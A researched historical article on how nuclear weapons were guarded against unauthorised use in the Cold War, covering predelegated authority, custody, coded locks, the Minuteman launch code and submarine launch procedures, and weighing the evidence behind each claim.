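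This is hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' order that the Atlantic commander warn his bomber crews he might recall them. The Atlantic Command may have had a recall procedure that the other two commands lacked, or the Joint Chiefs may have required the warning even though the crews had no working recall signal. Ellsberg said that the situation had changed since then.

### What the Kennedy White House knew

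Ellsberg said in a 2017 interview, which Democracy Now! rebroadcast as *"The Doomsday Machine"*, that he briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, during Bundy's first month in the job. He told Bundy about the war plans and about Eisenhower's delegation of authority to "theater commanders", who were in charge of whole regions. He said Bundy found the delegation fairly shocking.

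In a written warning to Kennedy dated 30 January 1961, Bundy described the danger of a subordinate commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* gives the document's title as "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review", so Bundy was asking the new president to review National Security Council decisions he had inherited.

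The memorandum is strong evidence that Bundy thought a general could start a nuclear war after a conventional attack, because a "substantial Russian military action" need not involve nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence that the authority had spread down the ranks, since every officer is subordinate to the president and Bundy's description fits even the four-star general commanding American forces in Europe.

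It is also unclear where Bundy got his information. Ellsberg may have briefed him before or after 30 January, and one of Eisenhower's aides had already shown Kennedy a booklet about the instructions, so Bundy may have known about the delegation before the briefing. But if he was repeating what Ellsberg had told him, his memorandum does not independently confirm Ellsberg's account.

Bundy's talk of a "thermonuclear holocaust" was reasonable given the war plan of the time. Ellsberg said the plan called for all-out war however fighting with the Soviet Union began, whether over Berlin, Iran or Yugoslavia. American forces would strike every Soviet town of more than 25,000 people and every city in China. He drafted a question about how many people this would kill, and Robert Komer, one of Bundy's aides, sent it to the Joint Chiefs in the president's name. They answered that 325 million would die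 in the Soviet Union and China. A further reply added about 100 million deaths each in eastern Europe, western Europe and neighbouring countries, many of them from fallout.

A commander answering an attack overseas could not strike the Soviet Union itself. But if he used nuclear weapons against Soviet forces, the president would have to decide what to do next, and according to Ellsberg, the only plan ready for a war with the Soviet Union was for all-out war.

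Witnesses differ slightly on how Kennedy responded. Ellsberg said Kennedy "chose to renew" the delegation. Carl Kaysen, who joined Bundy's staff in 1961 and became his deputy, recalled in a later interview that the White House neither withdrew nor reissued the instructions. Kaysen's version fits the documents better, since the National Security Archive found that Kennedy only "tacitly reaffirmed" the instructions. The commanders kept their authority either way, but a formal renewal would have meant Kennedy had considered the risk and accepted it. Leaving the instructions in place might mean only that he never got round to changing them.

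### How far to trust Ellsberg

In 1977 Ellsberg said publicly that Eisenhower had given commanders authority in advance and that it had continued under Kennedy and Johnson. Documents released in 1998 confirmed this main point. That makes him a more credible witness, though perhaps not by much, because someone with no inside knowledge could have made a good guess. General Partridge had spoken openly about the air-defence authority in 1957, Goldwater had raised the wider subject in 1964, and a House committee had heard testimony about it in 1976.

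Ellsberg's claim about the Pacific commander was more specific and has some support. The revised papers of 1968 mention the head of the Pacific Command among those whose "personal authority" could pass to someone else. He also said in 1977 that he had seen the Pacific commander's authorisation in Eisenhower's own handwriting. That doesn't match the other commanders' orders, which came from the Joint Chiefs. Felt may have had a separate letter from the president, or the reporter may have described a signed document as a handwritten one.

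Other people have sometimes overstated Ellsberg's claims. A 2017 post on the blog Naked Capitalism introduced his *Democracy Now!* interview by saying that "numerous field-level commanders" could have started a nuclear war, but in the passage it quoted, he was talking about theatre commanders, of whom there were only a few.

| Claim | Present evidence | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The heads of the main commands had advance authority | Presidential papers and orders from the Joint Chiefs | Already confirmed |
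| Felt had it by about 1960 | Ellsberg, with indirect support from the papers of 1968 | Felt's own order, or a letter from Eisenhower |
| Felt passed it to the Seventh Fleet | Ellsberg alone | Pacific Command's orders to the fleet |
| Felt lost contact with Washington on most days | Ellsberg alone | Communications logs from Hawaii |
| The major at Kunsan would have launched without an order | Ellsberg alone, reporting one conversation | Testimony from the major, his pilots or other officers at the base |

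The claim about Kunsan is the hardest of these to check. The base's standing orders might turn up in an archive, but they would show only what the major was forbidden to do, which nobody disputes. What he would have done depended on his character, and even he may not have known. He was answering a hypothetical question from a visiting Washington consultant, and it is easy to talk boldly about an emergency that has not happened. On the other hand, he had little to gain by telling the consultant that he planned to disobey his orders.

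The details may also have shifted over the decades. The number of aircraft changed from twelve to ten, a minor difference. The remark that the other pilots "might as well all go" closely resembles the reasoning of a general in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Ellsberg pointed out. He placed the conversation several years before the film, but the brief 1977 report doesn't include the remark, and the film may have influenced how he remembered the conversation.

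Ellsberg once had nuclear papers that might have helped to check his account. He had copied them along with the Pentagon Papers, and described them as mostly his own notes, with some word-for-word extracts. According to *An Ordinary Insanity*, a documentary filmed a year before his death, he gave thousands of documents to his brother Harry, who put them in a green rubbish bag inside a cardboard box and buried it in the local dump. An old stove marked the place until a tropical storm sent it down the hill. Harry, his wife and a friend searched for almost a year without finding the right bag. Any notes on Kunsan in it could have shown what Ellsberg wrote down at the time, but his report would still have been the only evidence of what the major said.

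## What stopped soldiers and airmen from using a weapon without an order?

The pilots Ellsberg described at Kunsan could have used their bombs without a code, because American nuclear weapons had no coded locks in 1960. Such locks had hardly been necessary in the late 1940s, when civilians kept the nuclear cores. That safeguard weakened through the 1950s as the military took over complete weapons, and by 1960 the armed forces relied mostly on guards, procedures and the two-person rule. The United States put coded locks on some weapons in Europe in 1962, but the crews of its land-based missiles could apparently launch without a code from outside until 1977.

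### How the military came to hold complete weapons

Truman refused to give up the weapons in 1948 but later relented. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide wrote for Kennedy's national security adviser, traces the change. In August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, the United States moved some non-nuclear components to bases in Britain. More went to ships and other overseas bases over the next two years. In April 1951 Truman approved a transfer that Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, regarded as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.

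Eisenhower went further in June 1953. The military held many bombs without cores, so he authorised the transfer of a core for each one. By October 1954 the Defense Department had asked for weapons amounting to about 45 per cent of the stockpile.

In May 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense agreed that civilian custodians would release every finished weapon they held to the local commander if the head of one of the main military commands declared a defence emergency. The custodian needed only a signed certificate with the right code word. Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, points out that the head of a command could declare the emergency on his own. A revised agreement in March 1960 required the order to come from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them. For nearly four years before that, a general or admiral could have had the weapons released without asking the president.

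On 26 February 1959 Eisenhower told the Commission to hand over every weapon already stored at military sites, including those above 600 kilotons, which the Commission had kept until then. This left it with only a general reserve, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The Joint Chiefs had earlier set that reserve at about a quarter of the stockpile, but had since asked to drop the fixed percentage. If the reserve was still about that size, the military now held roughly three-quarters of all American nuclear weapons. The Commission gave up the rest by 1967.

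The US stockpile had also grown, from 13 weapons in 1947 to 1,161 in 1953 and 12,305 in the middle of 1959. Three-quarters of the 1959 figure is more than 9,000 weapons. General James Gavin told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000.

Meanwhile, weapon designers had begun sealing the core permanently inside the weapon. A sealed weapon could be ready much sooner because nobody had to fetch and insert the core. In 1959 Eisenhower earmarked sealed weapons for air defence and for use against submarines, which were among the uses for which he gave commanders the most freedom to act without calling him.

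Custodians could still withhold parts that a sealed weapon needed to work. On some short-range missiles, they removed an arming plug and kept it until an order arrived. For the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile, they also kept parts of the rocket motor and controlled the firing console. The Defense Department used custodians with some American units too. As late as January 1969, state National Guard troops manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. These troops did not work for the Defense Department and could not legally hold the warheads, so a separate detachment at each site controlled access to the plug.

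### What the visitors found at NATO bases in 1960

American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. But in the late 1950s, NATO planned to use these weapons from the start of a war, and the European allies owned many of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. The Pentagon therefore stationed American custodians with the weapons. It considered a weapon to be in American custody if an ally would need "an act of force" to take it, but did not say how much force.

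In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete American nuclear weapons on board. In air forces he thought capable, two aircraft in each squadron had to be ready to take off within 15 minutes. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, complained that nobody had told it promptly.

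Members of Congress disagreed about when custody ended. Representative Chet Holifield thought the Pentagon could make a case that custody continued while an armed aircraft was on the ground, since this was almost the same as a soldier guarding a bunker. Once the aircraft took off, he said, the president had no constitutional power to give up the weapon unless war had begun. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost sole possession when the bomb was attached to the aircraft. The State and Defense departments rejected both views, arguing that the aircraft would stay on the ground until an attack was imminent, when the president could lawfully let it take off.

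Late in 1960 Holifield led a group of legislators on a tour of the bases, accompanied by Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The details of the best-known incident are hazy, but the visitors apparently found a German aircraft on the runway, ready to take off, with a nuclear weapon attached and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. The group saw a similar arrangement in Turkey.

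The sentry arguably met the Pentagon's definition of custody, because the pilot would have had to get past an armed man. But the sentry was one very young soldier, who would have had only seconds to decide whether to fire on an ally. He might have stopped the pilot before takeoff. After that, the pilot would have been alone with a working weapon, as at Kunsan, but unlike the pilots there, he would not have been American.

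The Jupiter missiles in Europe could not be launched unless an American officer and an officer of the host country each turned a key. This was better than a sentry because the American could prevent a launch by withholding his key instead of shooting someone. But the Defense Department's historians wrote that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

In a report early in 1961, Holifield's group accused the State and Defense departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act, and recommended a coded lock for every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. Kennedy had just taken office and was already reviewing nuclear policy, so he was ready to act on the report.

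### Kennedy's locks

The coded lock, or permissive action link (PAL), prevents anyone from arming a weapon without entering a code held by higher authority. It does much the same job as the separate core once did, but a headquarters can send a code by radio in seconds, while a core has to travel by road or air. The first PALs were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Some later models let commanders give two people half the combination each, which built the two-person rule into the lock. Electronic versions followed, with longer codes and a limit on wrong attempts.

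Unlike a PAL, a safety device prevents an accidental explosion in a fire or a crash, and does little to stop a person who intends to use the weapon and knows how. Officials understood the difference by about the time of the NATO tour. An early study of weapon safety, published by the National Security Archive, lists deliberate unauthorised human acts as a separate hazard from accidental ones.

In April 1961 Kennedy approved a new policy for NATO that called for quickly securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorised use. It also recommended telling local commanders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president "or those to whom his authority had been transmitted". That last phrase left room for Eisenhower's advance instructions. The Joint Chiefs did not readily accept the policy and replied that existing NATO strategy was flexible enough.

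Kennedy first ordered the locks in April 1962, directing the Commission to develop and produce them as soon as practicable. In June he issued National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which dealt specifically with locks for nuclear weapons in NATO. The project received the highest national priority in March 1963. By August 1963 officials were also considering a lock for Minuteman, the new land-based missile. In July 1964 the deputy secretary of defense wrote to the White House about changes in how the services would fit locks to various weapons.

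The first locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not have them. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if necessary to stop anyone from launching them without the president's explicit permission. Kennedy also needed NATO to be ready for war, so that same week he relaxed an earlier restriction on loading American weapons onto its alert aircraft.

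The American military resisted the locks for a long time because it cared more that weapons would always work when ordered than that they would never go off without an order. The services eventually accepted locks partly because, in a crisis, they could scatter locked weapons away from storage sites that an enemy could easily find, without losing control over their use.

Installation was slow even in Europe. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey, over Cyprus), the secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still lacked locks and that some local commanders wanted those weapons. Installing the rest of the locks took about two more years, and in 1981 roughly half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

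| Weapons | Main safeguard around 1960–62 | When an outside code became necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on allied aircraft in Europe | An American sentry and custodian | From 1962, with gaps until about 1976 |
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey | An American officer's key | Not by October 1962 |
| American long-range bombers | Crew procedures | By 1976–77 |
| Minuteman missiles | Two crews of two officers | 1977, on Blair's evidence |
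| Navy weapons at sea, including those on submarines | Crew procedures and keys | The Navy went without PALs at sea |

Kennedy's officials distrusted allied pilots and feared that weapons might fall into foreign hands, so they locked the weapons exposed to those risks first. They were slower to lock weapons that only Americans handled, even though these included the largest ones.

### General Power

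General Thomas Power headed Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964. A general who had served under him later recalled worrying that Power "was not stable" yet controlled so many weapons and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. This subordinate also said that before the locks were installed, the command could do a great deal on its own, and that Power knew it.

Power was unusual in having both conditional authority to use nuclear weapons, under the 1959 instructions, and, through his crews, something close to the physical ability to use them. His bombers and missiles then had no locks whose codes were held above his headquarters. He would still have needed other officers to help him send an order and crews to carry it out, but those crews had trained to obey orders from his headquarters quickly, and few of them could have told whether Power was entitled to give a particular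 order.

The evidence about Power's character is thin because it comes from one colleague's memory, and nobody has shown that Power ever came close to giving such an order. Still, a subordinate who doubted his commander's stability evidently saw no mechanism in the system that would have stopped him, whereas a lock with the code kept in Washington would have.

### Was the Minuteman code really all zeros?

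Minuteman missiles first went on alert during the Cuban crisis. Bruce Blair, whose work on predelegation is discussed earlier, helped operate them from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he was a launch officer for ten missiles and a backup for forty more. He later claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

The claim that the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The military answered that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported.

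Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force documents. The technical manual in force in June 1973 required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a step for enabling the missiles but none for entering a different code first. A March 1978 manual added a step in which the crew inserted an unlock code. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme called Rivet Save. One aim of the programme was to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. The code would then arrive with the order to launch.

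The command's history is the strongest of these documents, because it comes from the organisation that ran the missiles and does not depend on Blair's memory. It shows that until 1977 crews had whatever code they needed inside the launch centre, so a crew that decided to act without an order would not have needed anything from outside.

It is less certain that the code was all zeros. The 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that the equipment sent to the missile when a crew member turned the enabling switch. Perhaps the crew's switches were set to zero while the panel supplied a different code. In that case the Air Force's denial could be literally true, and so could Blair's account of what the crews did. The denial would still have been misleading, as Blair complained, because it left out the 1977 change.

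The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had studied PALs, raised another objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), arguing that an earlier note by Blair confused PALs with "use control systems". A PAL is part of the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it, while the Minuteman system prevented the missile from launching. The distinction matters to an engineer, or to anyone worried about the theft of a warhead, but it makes little difference to whether a crew could have fired the missile, since either system would have stopped a crew that didn't have the code.

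Even after a missile had been unlocked, two separate launch centres had to command the launch, according to the military's reply to Congress, as quoted by the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020). Two officers in one centre therefore could not fire a missile by themselves, even with the code in the room, and the smallest group that could have launched one before 1977 was four officers.

Two crews, only four officers in all, could in principle have launched up to 50 missiles if they agreed to act. But finding willing colleagues was dangerous, because an officer who suggested an unauthorised launch to three others would have needed all three to agree, or at least not to report him.

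### The British bomb with a simple key

Until the end of the century, Britain kept a weapon with even less protection, the WE.177 bomb, which Royal Air Force and Royal Navy aircraft carried. *A History of the UK WE 177* (2019), by the British research group BASIC, follows its development from 1959. In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that airmen armed the RAF's nuclear bombs by turning a key like that of a bicycle lock, and that the bombs had no other security. The World Socialist Web Site (2007) and the historian P. D. Smith, in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (2007), repeated the claim, but both relied on the broadcast and so do not independently confirm it.

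The bomb remained in service until 31 March 1998, according to a defence minister's answer in Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. If the BBC was right, more than thirty years after Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe, an RAF bomb still depended on a key that a distant headquarters did not have to release.

Such a key makes it harder to arm a bomb by accident, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse by someone who has the key or can get it. The RAF had to rely on armed guards, rules about who could approach the aircraft, and the people it chose for the work. A pilot who had taken off with the bomb and the means to arm it would have been in much the same position as the men at Kunsan.

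### A second person, and the right kind of person

Where weapons had no lock, armed forces relied on the two-person rule and on choosing their people carefully. The rule works well when both people are awake, know the job and are willing to challenge each other. But Blair wrote that Minuteman crews had slept on duty for years, in open violation of the rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it.

Sleeping crews were also the reason for the 1977 change. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, each of which would go on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. According to the command's own history, the new equipment was meant "to prevent unauthorized launch" during those naps. Kennedy's officials had considered a Minuteman lock in 1963 as a way to control nuclear weapons, but on this evidence the crews finally got one because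 the Air Force wanted to cut staff.

Later lapses were less serious because the locks were in place. In July 2008 three members of a Minuteman crew in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area with classified launch-code devices in their possession. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force removed them from missile duty, cut their pay for two months, and disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most of the incidents he described were mundane, such as faulty equipment, but the list also included cases in which people broke the safety rules on purpose.

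The American armed forces now vet nuclear personnel through the Personnel Reliability Program. Before someone starts work, officials look into their background and medical history, including their mental health, and their commander decides whether they are suitable. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues are supposed to report heavy drinking, drug use, debts, or a sudden change in behaviour, and the commander can suspend a person from nuclear duties at once.

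Screening probably removes many of the people most likely to do something reckless. But it looks for signs of instability or disloyalty, and the major at Kunsan, as Ellsberg described him, showed neither. He meant to disobey only to protect his men, and a psychiatrist might well have passed him. A lock would have stopped his pilots from using the weapons whatever their reasons, even if they honestly believed that war had begun.

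Vetting is also weaker near the top. A lieutenant's superiors can take him off duty the same afternoon they begin to doubt him, but Power's subordinates could not suspend him if they were worried. The armed forces also want people who will launch promptly on a valid order, not only people who show restraint, which is why Major Hering's question about the president's sanity ended his career. A crew made up entirely of men who never asked such questions would very reliably carry out a genuine order, but might also carry out a false one.

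The Air Force's 1977 decision suggests that it had only limited trust in vetting. All of its launch officers had passed the checks, yet it would not let one sleep while the other stayed awake until it had removed the code from the room. Before then, no code held in Washington prevented a crew from launching without an order. The second crew and the character of the people involved were a large part of the reason none did.

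Vetting is still necessary when weapons have locks, because somebody has to hold the codes, and in a crisis commanders may give them out early so that the weapons will be ready. On the American B-1 bomber, for example, ground crews unlocked the PALs on the weapons before an alert aircraft took off, and a second coded system kept the crew from releasing them. Where there was no second system, once a crew had received its code, the only remaining safeguards were procedure and the crew members' checks on each other.

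## Could a submarine crew launch on its own?

Until 1997, the crew of an American missile submarine could have launched its missiles without a code from anyone ashore if enough of them had agreed. The rules forbade a launch without an order, and no officer could launch alone. British crews still needed no outside code in 2019. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba may have come close to using a nuclear torpedo while out of contact with Moscow.

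### Why navies did not want a lock

Sea water blocks most radio signals. In the late 1980s the U.S. Naval Institute published two opposing articles on what this meant for American missile submarines, one by a defence analyst named Kelley and the other by Rear Admiral W. J. Holland. Kelley explained that very low frequency signals reach only about 30 feet down, so a submarine had to slow down and trail a long antenna just below the surface to receive them. Extremely low frequency signals go much deeper, but they carry so little information that a three-letter message took about 15 minutes. The Navy used them mainly to tell a submarine to come up and listen, and one nuclear strike could have disabled the system. To reply, a submarine had to raise an antenna above the water, which might give away its position.

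Missiles with a lock that opens only with a code from ashore can't be launched if the radio links to shore fail. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said that submarine missiles had no such locks because transmission of the code "might conceivably be broken off" while the boat was deep underwater. If the missiles had locks, an enemy who could not find the submarines might still disarm them by destroying the transmitters.

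But an order to launch has to reach the submarine in much the same way as a code. A crew that could not receive a code would probably not receive an order either, and without an order it was not supposed to fire. A lock would therefore have prevented a legitimate launch mainly in unusual cases. For example, a surviving commander with predelegated authority might have been able to send an order but not the code. Or a government might have wanted its submarines to retaliate after everyone ashore who could give an order was dead, which Britain plans for.

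Holland denied that communications were weak. The Navy had very low frequency transmitters around the world, and since 1973 it had kept aircraft in the air that could take over if an attack destroyed the transmitters. He said submarines began to receive an order before it arrived at the land-based missile centres. If he was right, a lock would have hardly hindered retaliation, and McNamara's reason for leaving it out no longer applied. The Navy's other argument was that a launch needed so many people that a lock would add nothing.

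### How a crew handled an order

Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed weapons safety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, described the launch procedure in an article for the Naval Submarine League around 1999. When an emergency action message arrived, the crew decoded it to learn which targets to strike and when. The message also contained a value that had to match, character for character, a sealed value kept on board, which no one could access alone.

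If the format was correct, the values matched and the message made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that "the release of nuclear weapons has been directed." The executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The sailors who prepared the missiles could go ahead only after hearing both men. Drills and test launches used different words, so the sailors could tell from the wording that this was not practice.

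The officers also kept the keys apart. John Weinstein, who worked on nuclear policy for the Navy, described who controlled them in a late-1980s article for the Naval Submarine League. Only a two-person team could get the keys to the missile fire-control system, only the captain could get the keys to the launchers, and the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain, the executive officer and a two-person team each checked independently that the order was genuine. The captain could stop the launch at any point.

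That makes five people, if nobody filled two roles: the two with the fire-control keys, the captain, the executive officer and the weapons officer. Knight-Boyle gives a figure of four officers for today's submarines. Many more sailors had to work the boat and ready the missiles, and the Navy counted them as part of the safeguard too.

The rest of the crew were a weaker safeguard than the officers because most of them never saw the message. A missile technician heard two senior officers say that an order had come, but had no way to check. An unauthorised launch would have needed about five people who knew there was no order and a larger number who believed there was one. The second group could have prevented the launch only if they had become suspicious, perhaps because there had been no news of a crisis.

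Their training did not encourage suspicion. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill aboard the USS *Pennsylvania* in which the crew simulated launching three missiles, with the weapons officer holding the trigger. The commander said that nobody on board wanted a launch, but that the crew had to practise because they would carry out the order if it came.

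### The argument over American submarines

Weinstein called it "completely false" that the Navy's procedures were too weak to prevent an unauthorised launch. He quoted a 1984 memorandum from the chief of naval operations, which said that a submarine commander could not fire nuclear weapons under any circumstances without specific authorisation from the president or his successor. The memorandum also cited the separate keys, the independent checks on the order, and the Navy's screening and monitoring of everyone involved.

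Kelley agreed that the rules required a presidential order and that a deranged captain could not launch alone, but he argued that a crew acting together physically could. In 1985 Commodore Theodore Lewin, who directed the Navy's strategic submarine division, told Congress that a launch without a presidential command was "procedurally" impossible. When asked, he confirmed that nothing in the machinery required a presidential unlock.

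Lewin's answer settles whether a crew was physically able to launch in that period, and the 1984 memorandum does not contradict it. The memorandum describes who had the authority to fire and how the officers divided the keys, but all the keys were on the boat. Kelley noted that a fully loaded Trident submarine carried 192 warheads. He thought the Navy's request for an exemption from a safeguard that protected the president's control suggested that the Navy did not trust its own communications.

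Holland defended the Navy again about a decade later in a Naval Submarine League letter, *On Crimson Tide*. He wrote that the critics had never accepted that an unauthorised launch would require too many people to happen, because they believed mechanical locks were a better safeguard than people. As he understood it, the Air Force had chosen locks for Minuteman when it cut the crew in each launch centre to two, from four for the older Titan missile. Submarines had no such shortage of people.

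The Minuteman example supports Holland to some extent. The Air Force seems to have treated locks as a replacement for people, and did so again in 1977 when it wanted to let one officer sleep. But members of a submarine crew were less independent of each other than two Minuteman crews in separate launch centres. They had spent weeks together under one captain, and several of them reported to him directly. Holland also said that many critics really wanted nuclear disarmament. That may have been true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether a crew could have launched.

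### The captain's key

In February 1990 Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each review their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launches. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that he called this a "fail-safe review", after a 1962 novel. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee delivered its final report in 1992.

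Much of that report is still secret. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the public parts. Cheney asked the committee whether it was desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea. He also asked about devices that could destroy a missile after launch, which might have let the government stop an unauthorised strike already on its way. Very little is publicly known about what happened to that second idea.

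According to Lyman, the committee recommended locking an essential part of the submarine's launch system in a safe on board and sending the combination only with a launch order. Cheney told the Navy to do it. President Clinton's administration then reviewed the whole nuclear force, and he approved the review's recommendations on 18 September 1994, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995). Four days later, the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced one of them, that all American nuclear weapons systems, "including submarines", should have coded control devices by 1997.

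The Navy met that deadline. Lyman wrote that it installed the system in every missile submarine during the summer of 1997 and put it fully into effect on 1 October. NTI, which relied on secondary sources for this point, gives 1996 or 1997. Lyman's date is probably better because it is more precise and he worked in the field.

The Navy chose to lock away the captain's key. The key had been kept with the sealed authentication values in a safe that two crew members could open together. The Navy moved it to a new safe with two combination locks, both set to the same combination. Either lock opens the safe, so a single faulty lock cannot prevent a launch. A team from ashore splits into two groups to set the combination, and each group knows only half of it. At sea, the crew works out the full combination from a value in the emergency action message.

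Lyman distinguished this arrangement from a PAL because it controls a key and does not lock the warheads or the missile tubes. That let the Navy meet some awkward requirements. Crews still had to be able to maintain the missiles, fire unarmed test missiles while carrying armed ones, and throw a missile overboard in an emergency. The change could not lengthen the launch message, delay a launch, or affect equipment that the United States shared with Britain, which had bought the same missile.

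A safe may be easier to defeat than a lock built into a warhead, because a crew at sea has tools and plenty of time. But the officers would have to break into the safe, and other people on board would probably notice. Before October 1997, the officers could have taken out the key quietly.

The reason for the change is uncertain because the committee's reasoning is in the part of its report that remains secret. The only account comes from Lyman, a former submariner who sympathised with the Navy. He said that the committee had considered the possibility of a rogue crew and found the idea "fallacious". In his account, the Navy accepted the safe because the Cold War was over and a slightly slower or less certain response had become tolerable, and because a working combination would give the captain another sign that his order was genuine. Nunn had asked for a review because he was worried about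 unauthorised launches, and the safe greatly reduced that danger, whatever the committee thought of it.

### The British letters of last resort

Britain took the opposite approach. Rear Admiral John Gower, who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can authorise a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may name deputies to take over if he or she dies. Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times.

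Britain is small enough that one massive attack might kill the prime minister and the deputies and destroy much of the communications system. Soon after taking office, each prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captain of each missile submarine with instructions for what to do if that happens. Nobody else knows what the letters say, so an attacker has to consider that the prime minister may have ordered retaliation. According to Gower, this helps to deter an attack even if the prime minister has told the captains not to retaliate. The government made the practice public only in 2008, when it cooperated with a BBC radio programme.

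A letter of this kind would be useless if the missiles needed a code from London, because London might have been destroyed. Gower says this is why the British system has no PALs, "either physical or electronic". He infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of possible enemies. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1995 whether British Trident missiles would have coded control devices, the minister replied that the government did not comment on such arrangements in detail, according to Hansard (1995).

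According to Gower, the main safeguards against misuse are that people work in pairs and that launching takes time. Two operators handle a launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate it using two separate sets of codes. The missiles have had no targets set since 1994, and in peacetime the submarine is several days away from being ready to fire. Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long series of checks to confirm that Britain has suffered a devastating attack.

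These checks would work well against a forged order or a hasty captain, but less well against a crew that had decided to ignore them. The missing targets are not much of an obstacle either, since the submarine already carries targeting information. Britain relies on its crews much as the United States did before 1997.

The letter resembles American predelegation, except that the British captain has far more time than Eisenhower's commanders would have had. Because nobody can find his submarine, he loses nothing by waiting another day to see whether the BBC or the Navy comes back on the air. If the prime minister's letter left the decision to the captain, he would have launch authority himself but would not know it until he opened the letter.

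France also leaves the decision to one person. NATO can ask its three nuclear members to use their weapons in the alliance's defence, but Gower notes that the French president would decide for France, as the American president and the British prime minister would for their countries. It is much less clear what a French crew could physically do without that decision. French submarines may belong with the British ones or with the post-1997 American ones, so the question has to stay open in a careful count.

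### What happened on B-59?

The best-known story about a submarine crew and a nuclear weapon comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Over the following weeks American ships and aircraft hunted them and forced three to the surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

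In the usual version, the captain of the submarine B-59, Valentin Savitsky, decided on 27 October to fire his nuclear torpedo because he thought war had begun. The rules required the senior officers to agree unanimously, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives this version. In *Exposed*, another National Interest article, two officers could normally approve the launch, but Arkhipov also had a say because he happened to be aboard. The story spread after a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

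Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave the account that made the incident famous, translated in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov said the submarine was underwater with its batteries almost flat. The temperature had reached 45 to 50°C, carbon dioxide was building up, and men on duty were fainting. American ships had been dropping small depth charges around it for about four hours when a stronger explosion shook the boat. Savitsky, who had been unable to contact the General Staff, lost his temper and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to get it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. Then he controlled himself, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

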